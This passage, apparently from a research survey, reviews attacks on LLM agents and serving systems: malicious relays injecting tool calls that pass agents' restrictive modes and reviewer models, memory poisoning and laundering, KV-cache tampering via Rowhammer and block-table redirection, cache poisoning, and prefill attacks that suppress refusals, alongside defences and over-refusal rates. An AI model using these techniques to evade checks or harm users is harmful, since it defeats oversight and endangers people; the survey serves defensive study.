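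*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 paid relays and 400 free ones, and found that one paid relay and eight free ones were already inserting malicious code. Two used triggers that made this harder to detect. Seventeen relays used decoy cloud credentials that the researchers had let them see, and one stole cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned. The paid relays came from online marketplaces and small storefronts, and the free ones from public communities, so the 2% rate of code insertion may not apply to established companies.

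Attackers can also compromise well-known relay software. In March 2026, someone released malicious versions of LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source relay, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). These versions stole credentials. They are not known to have changed any replies, but an attacker with that much control could also have changed them.

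Fu and colleagues also tested what happens when a relay inserts a malicious tool call into a coding agent's work. They wrote 400 malicious calls, including some that stole private data or installed harmful packages, and tried each on three software repair tasks. The relay either replaced the model's reply with the call, added the call to the reply, rewrote the explanation to match the call, or regenerated the whole reply around the call. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls, even in their more restrictive modes.

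The restrictive modes failed for two reasons. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this only by instructing the model, so the software still runs a command that the relay adds later. Other modes have a model review each action, but the review request goes through the same relay. The researchers did not test the mode in which a person approves each action, so the result does not show that careful users would miss the attack.

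### Can a filter recognise a false memory?

A filter can check memories when the agent saves them or when it retrieves them. This works best when the attack looks unusual. Tian and colleagues tried three common detectors on retrieved memories, but these only lowered InjecMEM's overall success rate from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. A filter for improbable text stopped the attack completely, because the optimised string looks like gibberish, but it also blocked 71.8% of harmless memories.

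Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the questions used in MINJA. When told to look for claims that one patient's data was under another's name, it caught at least 130 of 135 attack questions on each medical dataset, but none on the other two agents. When told more generally to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 on the shopping agent and 123 of 135 on one medical dataset, where it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

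Plain false statements are even harder to detect. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added three false memories for each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, such as a wrong count of the user's playlists. A language model wrote them in a single attempt. They contained no instructions and made up 1.2% of the memory, but the agent's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A four-stage filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test let through all 360 false memories. A filter can't recognize a wrong count without the correct one, which is the kind of fact the memory exists to supply.

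*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends narrow rules about what an agent may save. For example, a rule against saving payment details from web pages would block those details whether or not they were true. It would not stop the agent from saving false statements of a kind it is allowed to save.

### Separating memories by user

Giving each user a separate memory stops a stranger from corrupting a victim's agent through ordinary questions, because that agent never retrieves the stranger's records. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around this by hijacking the victim's account. But that is much harder than asking 15 questions from one's own account, so separation would still make MINJA much less easy to use. The drawback is that each agent can learn only from its own user's past cases.

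Keeping each user's saved data separate does not protect users from malicious text that their own agents read and save. It also does not stop an attacker who can edit a user's saved files, or a malicious relay that handles the user's messages.

### Recording where a memory came from

An agent can label each memory with its source and prefer those from sources it trusts. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi built. It scores each memory as

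$$\text{score} = w_s \cdot \text{similarity} + w_p \cdot \text{trust},$$

where similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question, and $w_s$ and $w_p$ are weights. With the original weights, the trust term could make up for a difference in similarity of at most 0.175. The false memories gained 0.32 just by using the question's wording, so the defence had no detectable effect.

Raising $w_p$ increased that margin to about 0.54. In a test where most of the untrusted memories were harmless, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0%. But when the correct answers also came from untrusted sources, the agent never retrieved any of them, and accuracy fell to 4.2%. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works well in both situations. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted memories the agent retrieves instead of lowering their scores, but nobody has built that version yet.

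The labels can also be wrong. If an agent saves its own summary of a hostile web page, the summary may look like the agent's own memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering, and argues that a memory should keep a record of where its content came from, however often the agent rewrites it. The agent could still read the memory, but the recorded origin would limit which actions the memory could justify. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) also combines lasting records of origin with a check before the agent acts.

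### Signed, append-only logs

Digital signatures can also protect an agent's memory. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) sign every entry with its writer's secret key and add a fingerprint of the entry to a log that can be extended but not altered without detection. This stops an attacker who can access the storage but not the program that holds the keys.

Signatures can't detect laundering, because the agent writes the summary itself and signs it with its own key. In a test of three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped only one.

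MemLineage therefore also estimates how much each retrieved memory influenced a new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every link between a new memory and an outside source is above a threshold, MemLineage treats the new memory as untrusted. The agent can still use it to answer questions, but not to justify sensitive actions such as payments. This stopped all three attacks. In a further test on six banking tasks, with a deliberately vulnerable setup, the attack succeeded on all six without the defence and on none with it.

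These are small tests with fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew the threshold might get around it by having the agent rewrite a claim several times. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a strength of

$$0.9 \times 0.7^{4} \approx 0.22,$$

so a threshold of 0.3 would lose track of the outside source. A lower threshold would catch it but would probably restrict more harmless memories. Signing and logging take less than a millisecond per operation. One of the three methods for estimating influence asks a second language model, which takes much longer.

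*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticises MemLineage for never letting outside information support an action, even when the information is legitimate. If a user asks an agent to pay an emailed invoice, for example, the amount and account number have to come from the email. The paper's own design lets such information gain authority if other sources confirm it. According to Karunanidhi, the paper includes a computer-checked proof that tracking a memory's content or derivation is not enough when an attacker can launder the memory.

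Logs offer less protection against a relay. Liu and colleagues tested append-only logging as one of their defences, but a log on the user's machine would record whatever the relay sent. It could help an investigator work out afterwards what the agent did, but it would not stop the agent from doing it.

### Making the plan again from the user's request

An attacker who can change only the stored plan cannot change the user's request. Before an important step, an agent could therefore discard its plan and make a new one from the request, which would remove anything the attacker had inserted.

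Agent-E uses a weaker defense, in which the planner compares the existing plan with the request. This is probably why unrelated steps never led it to leak private data. A plausible chain of steps can still pass that comparison, but would be unlikely to appear in a new plan. Patlan and colleagues did not test the stronger defense of writing a new plan. It would require more calls to the model, and the agent would have to keep a record of finished work to avoid repeating it. Attackers could target that record too. They could also get their step into the new plan if the planner reads a false history or a hostile web page, and a relay could change the plan on its way back.

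### Checking before the agent acts

A check just before a consequential action has the advantage that it doesn't matter which part of the record the attacker changed. Nakash and colleagues tried three checks on an agent's thoughts against their foot-in-the-door attack:

| Check | Attack success, four models | Harmless thoughts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5–96.0% | – |
| The agent's instructions tell it to reconsider | 63.6–93.9% | 0% |
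| A separate model looks for hesitation in the thought | 62.0–85.6% | 0% |
| A separate model judges whether the action is safe | 2.0–12.7% | 16% |

Only the last check worked well, and it had the most false alarms. If an agent had ten harmless thoughts during a task and the check had an independent 16% chance of flagging each one, it would raise at least one false alarm in 83% of tasks. The researchers warn that people who see so many alerts may start approving them without reading them. The check also needs the right evidence. For example, if a false memory gives the wrong account number for a regular bill, the payment may look safe.

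A check against a malicious relay has to use a connection that bypasses the relay. Fu and colleagues gave Claude Code a separate reviewer that contacted its provider directly, and tried four models in that role. The reviewers blocked between 39% and 64% of the malicious calls. They did best when the relay crudely replaced the whole reply, and none blocked more than 52% when it used a subtler method. Between 9% and 53% of what the reviewers blocked was harmless, depending on the model and method.

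A simpler check that allowed only approved web addresses and software packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. It could not detect harm that involved neither, such as a bug added to the user's own code.

A person could approve each action instead, but the relay can also rewrite the explanation shown beside the command, so the user would have to judge the command itself. Many users of coding agents don't review commands. When Liu and colleagues set up decoy relays to see who would use them, 401 of the coding sessions that came through were already in a mode that runs commands without approval.

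## Can the cached numbers behind the text be altered?

The KV cache stores the numbers the software has computed for earlier tokens. An attacker who edits it leaves no text that somebody could later read, unlike one who rewrites a reply, a plan or a memory.

In each layer, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every earlier token, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values $v_j$:

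$$\text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the reply grows, so the server computes them once and caches them. Changing a cached key changes how much attention the model pays to that token, and changing a cached value changes the information it takes from that token.

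Servers also reuse caches between requests. A company's chatbot may put the same system prompt before every customer's question, so recomputing the prompt's cache each time would be wasteful. By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, keeps one copy of that cache in GPU memory, in blocks of 16 tokens, and every request that begins with the same text reads that copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, point out that nothing checks whether a block has changed since the server stored it. Changing a block does not change the existing text on the screen, in the saved transcript or in the safety filter's input.

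### Overwriting part of the history

The most direct attack is History Swapping, from *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* The attacker needs read and write access to the cache, either in storage or as it moves between a protected processor and less trusted hardware.

The researchers asked four Qwen 3 models to explain how to make espresso. They also had each model write about the life cycle of a star and saved the cache from that reply. Partway through the espresso reply, they overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of its cache with numbers from the star reply, then let the model continue.

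The attack changed the topic in 64 of 324 configurations, and all 64 overwrote every layer of the model. Overwriting only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The listed settings imply that 108 configurations overwrote every layer, so the attack worked in about 59% of those.

Replacing more of the cache had unpredictable effects. In one set of runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, with 25% replaced, the model wrote about coffee for about 800 tokens before switching to stars. With 50% replaced, it repeated patterns such as "1000" until it ran out of space. With 75% replaced, it switched to stars immediately but still ended with a table about coffee, perhaps because the untouched part of the cache held a plan for the ending.

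The study used only this one pair of harmless topics, so it doesn't show whether the attack could undo a refusal. Someone with this much access could often change the prompt instead, but that would leave evidence in the text.

Random damage to the cache can also ruin answers. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, added noise to cached keys, set them to zero or rotated them. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to a key, the score before scaling changes by

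$$|q \cdot (k+\delta) - q \cdot k| = |q \cdot \delta| \le \|q\|\,\|\delta\|,$$

so a small edit has a limited effect on that layer's scores. Larger edits reduced the score on a reading comprehension test from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100, while accuracy at judging the sentiment of a sentence fell by about 23%. This attack makes the model fail but doesn't steer it towards a particular answer.

### Flipping one bit

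An attacker without write access might still change the cache with Rowhammer, a technique that exploits a physical weakness in memory chips. A program that repeatedly accesses the same rows of memory can disturb neighboring rows enough to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. If two customers share a GPU, one might use this to change the other's memory.

Yamamoto and Matsuura used software to simulate bit flips in the cached values of a system prompt on Qwen3-8B. The cache stores each value as 16 bits. Flipping the bit with the largest effect on a value's size usually produced gibberish, which an operator would notice. Flipping any one of 13 other bits almost always left the replies coherent. Depending on the bit, one flip changed between 20% and 92% of the replies that used the prompt, and the effect did not fade over the next 100 requests. Requests with a different system prompt were unaffected.

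A changed reply can still be correct. In a follow-up, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often a flip made a correct answer wrong. These are the results for a flip that changes a value by between a quarter and a half:

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 13% | 0.29% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% |
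| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |

Even the 3.8% overstates the harm. Nearly half of those answers counted as wrong because they lacked a required closing tag. Changing which requests the server processed together, with no flip, made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong. The damage was mostly to questions the model sometimes got wrong anyway.

The researchers also tested a system prompt that forbade medical advice. After a flip, the model refused but then added a medical claim in 12 of 2,670 replies, all to the same two requests. The attacker in this study alters a random value in the cache and so can't choose which replies go wrong or what they say.

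Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025), in *CacheTrap*, looked for flips that give the attacker more control. Their attacker knows the victim model's architecture but not its weights, and searches for a suitable bit on a public model with the same architecture. The search first scores each layer by

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell = |\sigma(h_\ell) - \sigma(h_{\ell-1})|,$$

where $\sigma(h_\ell)$ is the spread of the numbers that leave layer $\ell$. A high score means that the layer changes the spread a lot, so damage there may have a larger effect. In the highest-scoring layers, the search looks for cached values that are large across many inputs, then tests what happens when it flips one of their bits. It concentrates on the last token of the prompt, which has the most direct influence on the next word.

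On five open models, one flip produced the attacker's chosen output almost 100% of the time. Without the flip the attacker has changed nothing, so accuracy is necessarily unharmed when the trigger is absent, which Al Nahian and colleagues also emphasise.

### Sending a request to somebody else's cache

Serving software also needs a record of which cache blocks belong to which request. In vLLM this is the block table. For the token at position $p$ in request $u$, with $B$ tokens per block, the software reads the block numbered

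$$b = T_u\!\left[\lfloor p/B \rfloor\right].$$

With 16-token blocks, entry 1 of the block table (counting from zero) holds the number of the block that contains position 20. If someone changes that entry, the model reads another block, which may contain part of another customer's conversation.

Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, redirected cache entries in two ways. In one example, the attacker asked about flu and received advice on treating stage 2 lung cancer, because the changed entry pointed to another patient's cache. In the other, a patient reported crushing chest pain and a numb arm, while the attacker described mild chest pain from food and stress. Once the patient's entry pointed to the attacker's block, the model no longer told the patient to seek immediate help.

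The researchers tested this second attack on 248 medical scenarios and seven small models by changing the table in software. They counted how often the new reply recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the patient's question. The rate ranged from 5.2% to 41.1%, depending on the model attacked and on which of five language models judged the replies. For Llama 3.2 1B alone, the rate ranged from 5.2% to 31.9% across judges. The attack can produce dangerous advice that looks plausible, but the judgements vary too much to show how often.

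The attacker also needs to predict which blocks the software will assign. This is possible on a newly started server, and on a busier one if enough blocks remain unused. Once the server has used every block, the attacker has to guess, and may reach an unrelated user's conversation or nothing useful.

### How close are the hardware attacks to real servers?

Wang and colleagues also carried out BlockJack with real Rowhammer bit flips against an official release of vLLM. They exposed a victim's text in 3 out of 10 campaigns and altered a victim's reply in 8 out of 10, with each campaign lasting up to 90 minutes.

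The demonstration used a desktop machine with memory known to be susceptible, and ran a 1-billion-parameter model on the processor instead of a GPU. It also involved pausing vLLM during the hammering and using a kernel module, which requires control of the operating system, to put the table in a vulnerable part of memory. A method that doesn't need the kernel module put the table in the right place in only 36 of 302 attempts, each of which took several minutes. With a GPU, current versions of vLLM normally keep the table in GPU memory, where nobody has yet demonstrated the full attack.

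Flipping a chosen bit in a shared system prompt's cache is also unproven on real hardware. Researchers have separately shown that an attacker can detect whether a prompt is cached and can flip bits in GPU memory, but not that the attacker can aim a flip at a long-lived shared block. CacheTrap targets the short-lived cache of a single request. Yamamoto and Matsuura say it tested the whole attack chain on physical hardware, whereas Wang and colleagues say it found which bits were useful to flip and separately reproduced an earlier bit-flipping experiment.

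The risk depends heavily on the hardware. Rowhammer works on some GPUs with GDDR6 memory, such as the RTX A6000, but Yamamoto and Matsuura know of no demonstration on GPUs with HBM, the memory in the most powerful data-centre chips. Error correction also reduces the risk. In one test on an A6000, it turned 94 bit flips into detectable errors and left one undetected. Some cloud providers leave it off because it uses some memory and reduces speed.

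vLLM's maintainers declined Yamamoto and Matsuura's report in April 2026 because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. In September they confirmed BlockJack as a vulnerability, and they have since proposed a fix.

### Poisoning a shared cache with ordinary requests

Some attacks need no hardware fault or system access because they exploit the fact that a passage's cached keys and values also depend on the text before it. Ordinary prefix reuse is safe in this respect because the server reuses a passage's cache only when all the preceding text matches too, so it would have computed the same numbers.

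Some newer systems reuse a passage's cache wherever the passage appears, which saves more computation when many people ask about the same document. The server may then load $C(X \mid p)$ for someone whose conversation never contained $p$.

In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed an attack based on this. The attacker sends a request containing a specially designed string of tokens followed by a common passage, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. The server caches the numbers for the passage. When another user's request includes the same passage, the server loads those numbers, and the attacker's string influences the answer even though it isn't in the user's request.

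The attacker finds the string with a Greedy Coordinate Gradient search. In the main tests, the attacker had a copy of the target model, the poisoned passage made up 30% of the user's context, and the questions came from four standard question sets. The paper reports an average success rate of 94%, which matches how often, on average, the answer changed at all. The model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time on average in the same tests.

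Success was much lower when the attacker prepared the string on a different model. A string made on Llama 3.1 8B produced the chosen answer about 37% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B and 13% on the smallest models. The attack also weakened as the conversation continued, but it still worked 47% of the time after about 2,000 tokens of unrelated text.

The attacker has to get the poisoned version into the cache before anyone else stores a clean one, and a user has to request the passage before the server deletes the poisoned version. Popular passages are likely to be cached already, and obscure ones may never be requested again. The attacker can measure response times to guess whether a passage is cached, but that test may store a clean copy. Zhang and colleagues did not attack a production service, though commercial software already offers this kind of reuse.

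### Deleted reasoning can still affect later answers

A related attack targets systems that save the caches of earlier reasoning to help with later questions. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, assume an attacker who can only chat with the system and choose which answers to save. The attacker leads the model to write a misleading passage of reasoning, $R_1$, and then a more innocent-looking response, $R_2$, that still contains the attacker's answer. The system deletes $R_1$ but keeps the cache of $R_2$. What remains of the deleted reasoning is the difference

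$$\Delta = C(R_2 \mid R_1) - C(R_2),$$

where $C(R_2)$ is the cache that the model would have computed from $R_2$ alone.

When a later question was identical to the one the attacker had prepared for, the attack succeeded 40% to 79% of the time, depending on the model and task. The visible response probably contributed, since it contained the attacker's answer. But the deleted reasoning also had an effect, because on every model and task the attack worked better with the original cache than with one computed from $R_2$ alone.

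With different but related questions, the attack succeeded on 16% to 46% of programming tasks and 20% to 24% of science questions. The science result is weak evidence because random guessing among four options would give the attacker's answer 25% of the time.

These tests also made the attack easier. The researchers built the store of saved reasoning in advance, apparently using only poisoned entries, whereas a real system would also retrieve many unpoisoned ones. In a separate test, though, they produced suitable pairs of passages through conversation in 85 of 90 trials.

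A filter designed to detect prompt injections flagged only 1% of the saved responses, which mostly contained a wrong answer, not hostile instructions.

### Keeping customers' caches apart

HijackKV and planted reasoning harm another user only if that user loads a cache the attacker created. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, and vLLM has an optional cache salt setting that limits sharing to a chosen group. The server then has to recompute the cache for the same system prompt or document for each group, so the extra computation grows with the amount of text the groups have in common.

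A salt does not stop BlockJack, because the block table can still point to any block in the same pool of memory. Running a separate copy of the serving program for each customer, with its own pool, does stop it, but the provider then loses the efficiency of processing different customers' requests together.

### Checking the cache before using it

Yamamoto and Matsuura propose storing a checksum, a short code computed from a block's contents, and checking it each time a request reuses the block. If the code no longer matches the contents, the server recomputes the block. The method caught all 120 simulated flips with no false alarms. A flip could still get through after the check but before the model reads the block, though it would affect only one batch of requests.

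They measured no slowdown, but they handled one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary GPU server, their method has to copy each block to the main processor. A block for Qwen3-8B is about 2.25 MiB, so reusing a 10,000-token prompt would require copying about 1.4 GiB for each request.

A checksum also can't detect HijackKV or planted reasoning, because nobody changes the numbers after the server computes them. It would miss BlockJack because the victim reads an intact block that belongs to someone else.

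To stop BlockJack, the software has to check which request owns the block. The fixes for vLLM and Sonar, a related serving program, keep a second record of each request's blocks and reject any entry that doesn't match. Wang and colleagues confirmed that both fixes prevented the changes they tested, with some loss of speed.

*KVGuard* (2026) describes a broader tool that records which requests may use each block and whether the software has filled it yet. The tool covers 29 past cache bugs in vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, and found 8 new violations. These programs can therefore mishandle caches even without an attacker. The tool slowed vLLM by 3.0% per token and SGLang by 7.4%. The researchers intend it mainly for testing and debugging.

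Hossain and colleagues tried lighter defences, such as clearing the cache periodically or smoothing out sudden changes in attention. Accuracy under attack was 60% with each defence, the same as with no defence. The attack in that test was too mild to show whether the defences work.

### Recomputing some of the numbers

Systems that reuse passages in new positions often recompute 10% to 20% of the cached tokens, because mismatched context lowers accuracy even without an attack. Recomputing more also weakens HijackKV. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the tokens, one that combines the rules of two existing systems and one that picks the tokens to which the user's question pays most attention:

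| Share recomputed | Attack success, combined rules | Relative cost | Attack success, attention | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13.0% | 4.02 |

When 20% of the cache is recomputed, choosing that part by attention gives much better protection for little extra overhead. But some attacks still succeed even when 80% is recomputed, and by then the server has lost most of the benefit of caching. Attackers can also include recomputation in their search, which raised success by up to 19 percentage points. Deleting cached tokens that seem unimportant or suspicious works worse, as the attack still succeeded 79% of the time after two such defences removed half the cache.

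A system can avoid the problem by computing each shared passage on its own before storing it, so that no user's earlier text can influence the result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is less applicable to systems that do this. The same approach would remove the effect of deleted reasoning, but it might also remove what makes those caches useful. It would also leave the wrong answer in the saved response. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest that a system check all the text that contributed to a cache before saving it, including the reasoning the system is about to delete.

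## Can a model be made to recover from a tampered start?

An attacker who writes the opening of a model's reply puts the model in a state that its safety training barely covered. Developers of open-weight models cannot prevent this, but they can try to make the model still refuse.

### Training on bad openings

Qi and colleagues followed their measurement of how shallow refusal training is with a proposed remedy. It is now usually called recovery training, and it uses examples that start badly. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that begins wherever the answer breaks off, even in the middle of a sentence. In half of the examples $k$ is zero, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The training minimises

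$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a text and $\alpha = 0.2$. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ and the model's own earlier answers $y'$, so that it keeps answering them as before.

With only 256 harmful examples, this training cut Llama-2 7B's share of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8% when the attacker supplied 5 harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when the attacker supplied 40. It also reduced the success rate of strings optimised with Greedy Coordinate Gradient on the same requests from 36.5% to 18.4%, and barely changed the model's score on a test of general helpfulness. However, all of these prefills were well within the 100-token maximum used in training.

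### How soon does the model turn back?

A model that eventually refuses may still have written something harmful first. Suppose that after a bad opening, a model has the same independent chance $q$ of turning back at each new sentence. The chance that it has turned back within $n$ sentences is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With two invented values of $q$, this gives:

| Chance per sentence | Within 3 sentences | Within 20 sentences |
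|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 20% | 49% | 99% |

The second model nearly always refuses before the end of a 20-sentence answer, but it writes an average of four harmful sentences first, and at least three about half the time. A refusal at that point could be too late if the dangerous part is a short list of materials, but soon enough if the request needs a long procedure.

The delay also complicates measuring recovery, because researchers who look for a refusal only in the next two or three sentences will count many of this model's replies as failures. If they check only whether the model refused at some point, they will miss the harm it did before refusing.

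### Recovery training against longer prefills

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested recovery training on much longer prefills. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and they used the first part of each as a prefill. They then checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

After a 500-token prefill, the ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. The recovery-trained version refused between 47% and 61% of the time. That is an improvement, but far short of what Qi and colleagues' results with short prefills suggested. Zhang and colleagues argue that recovery training only moves the point of failure deeper into the reply, so attackers can respond with longer prefills.

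Recovery training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used it as a baseline on five models and asked them 50 harmless questions from the XSTest benchmark that sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of them before recovery training and 26% after. Gemma 2 9B still answered all of them but gained little protection, with the average success rate of six prompt attacks falling only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Qwen2.5 14B was the only model that gained substantial protection without more needless refusals. The results therefore depend heavily on the model and probably on the training details.

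### Asking the model again partway through

Any-Depth Alignment keeps the model's weights unchanged and uses the assistant header, the few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. Refusal training teaches a model to decide just after this header whether to refuse. If the serving software inserts the header again in the middle of a reply, the model is back at the point where it normally makes that decision, now with the harmful text in its context.

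In the simpler version, called rethinking, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It copies the conversation, adds the header to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the reply with that refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the reply.

The other version also inserts the header but doesn't have the model write anything. A probe trained on about 30,000 conversations uses the model's activations at the header tokens to estimate whether the text so far is harmful. The check takes about 25 milliseconds because the software reuses the cached results for everything before the header.

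On Gemma 2 9B with 500-token prefills, rethinking led to refusals 79% to 94% of the time, and the probe stopped at least 99.7% of the replies. The probe stopped close to 100% on all the open models tested, with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Rethinking needs no access to the model's internals, so the researchers could also test it on Claude Sonnet 4, which accepted prefills. A 100-token prefill cut that model's refusal rate to below 25%, but rethinking raised it above 95% even with a 500-token prefill.

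Rethinking did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, but the probe still worked. This fits Kwon's finding that a prefilled model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. The probe only has to detect that representation, while rethinking works only if the model acts on it.

### How the refusal signal fades

*J-Anchor* traces what happens to these signals as the model reads a prefill. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method for translating the numbers inside a model into the words they make more likely. They chose one list of words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another associated with harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". At each token they measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed towards each list, and converted the result $c$ to a standard score

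$$z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless requests. A score of zero therefore means that the signal is no stronger than usual for a harmless request.

The harm and refusal signals were both high just before the reply and weakened as the prefill grew longer, but the refusal signal faded faster. By the end of the prefill, it had fallen to about its level for harmless requests, while the harm signal was still detectable. Once the model began generating its own text, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in attacks that failed than in those that succeeded.

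*Any-Depth Alignment* found that the harm signal at a newly inserted header became clearer as the reply got longer. But at the last ordinary token, it found that harmful and harmless replies became harder to tell apart, which is closer to the fading that *J-Anchor* describes.

### Putting the refusal signal back

The J-Anchor defence records both signals at the header before the prefill, where the attacker's opening cannot affect them. If neither signal is strong enough, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal,

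$$z^{*} = \rho \max(z_{\text{refusal}}, z_{\text{harm}}),$$

and adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the signal falls below that target during the prefill. The actual method tracks several refusal directions in each layer and sets a separate target for each. While the model writes the rest of the reply, the defence steps in only if a signal drops below its level before the prefill.

The researchers describe this as restoring the refusal that the model has lost, but the defence often sets a target above the original level. They set $\rho$ to 2 for Gemma 4 and to 3 for the other models. If the refusal score before the prefill was 2 and the harm score was 1.5, a $\rho$ of 3 would give a target of 6.

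They tested it with prefills of 500 tokens, taken from answers written by an uncensored model. The judge scored only the text that the target model added. These are the attack success rates on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set:

| Model | No defence | J-Anchor | Random directions | Rethinking | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 0.3% | 80.5% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
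| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 59.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 11.5% | 53.0% | 14.7% | 0.0% |

J-Anchor did very well on three models. Its weaker result, on Qwen3-8B with the StrongREJECT requests, appears in an appendix. Attacks on that model succeeded only 1.0% and 2.5% of the time on two other sets of requests, so the weakness varies by request set. Under a second judge, the StrongREJECT rate was 4.5%, but the 2.5% rate rose to 9.4%. The probe from Any-Depth Alignment protected Qwen3-8B better than J-Anchor did on StrongREJECT under both judges.

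The column for random directions shows a control experiment, in which the researchers applied the same kind of correction along random directions inside the model. This should not have restored refusal in particular. On three models, most of the attacks still worked, which supports the claim that the refusal direction matters. But on Gemma 4, the random correction was almost as effective as the real defence.

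J-Anchor's success on Gemma 4 is therefore not evidence for its explanation of why prefills work. Perhaps any large enough disturbance stops that model from continuing the attacker's text. The judge also counts incoherent text as harmless, so the random corrections may have produced nonsense instead of refusals. Reading a sample of the replies would help distinguish these possibilities.

### How many harmless requests do these defences refuse?

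*J-Anchor* also reports needless refusals on the 250 harmless questions in XSTest:

| Model | No defence | J-Anchor | Rethinking | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 7.6% | 40.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 16.0% | 37.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% | 6.4% | 48.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 5.6% | 25.6% | 21.2% |

J-Anchor caused few extra refusals, but both versions of Any-Depth Alignment look much worse than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of XSTest questions on Gemma 2 9B. One reason may be that the J-Anchor researchers had to train their own probes, since no ready-made ones existed for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

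The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. The judge in the table is a classifier called WildGuard. With a DeepSeek model as the judge instead, the probe's rate on Gemma 4 dropped from 60.4% to 12.8%, and the probe had fewer needless refusals than J-Anchor on all four models.

The second judge may overrate the probe, which stops a reply partway through, because a judge could easily count half an answer as a genuine attempt to help. Results on harmless mathematics problems suggest that the probe interrupted some useful answers. On one set, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 92% to 80% with the probe, but only to 90% with J-Anchor. J-Anchor therefore plausibly has an advantage in everyday use, though a smaller one than the table suggests.

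### Building more than one refusal mechanism

Coalson and Hong start from the finding that refusal in many models depends heavily on a single direction in their activations. If something suppresses that direction, the model complies. They call this failing open, like a security system that unlocks the door when one part breaks. They want models to fail closed, so that other mechanisms still produce a refusal.

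The training repeats a cycle up to ten times. Each cycle finds a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse, blocks it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them, so the model has to develop a new way to refuse each time. The training includes no prefilled harmful openings, so testing the model on them shows whether the extra mechanisms also help against an attack they were not designed for.

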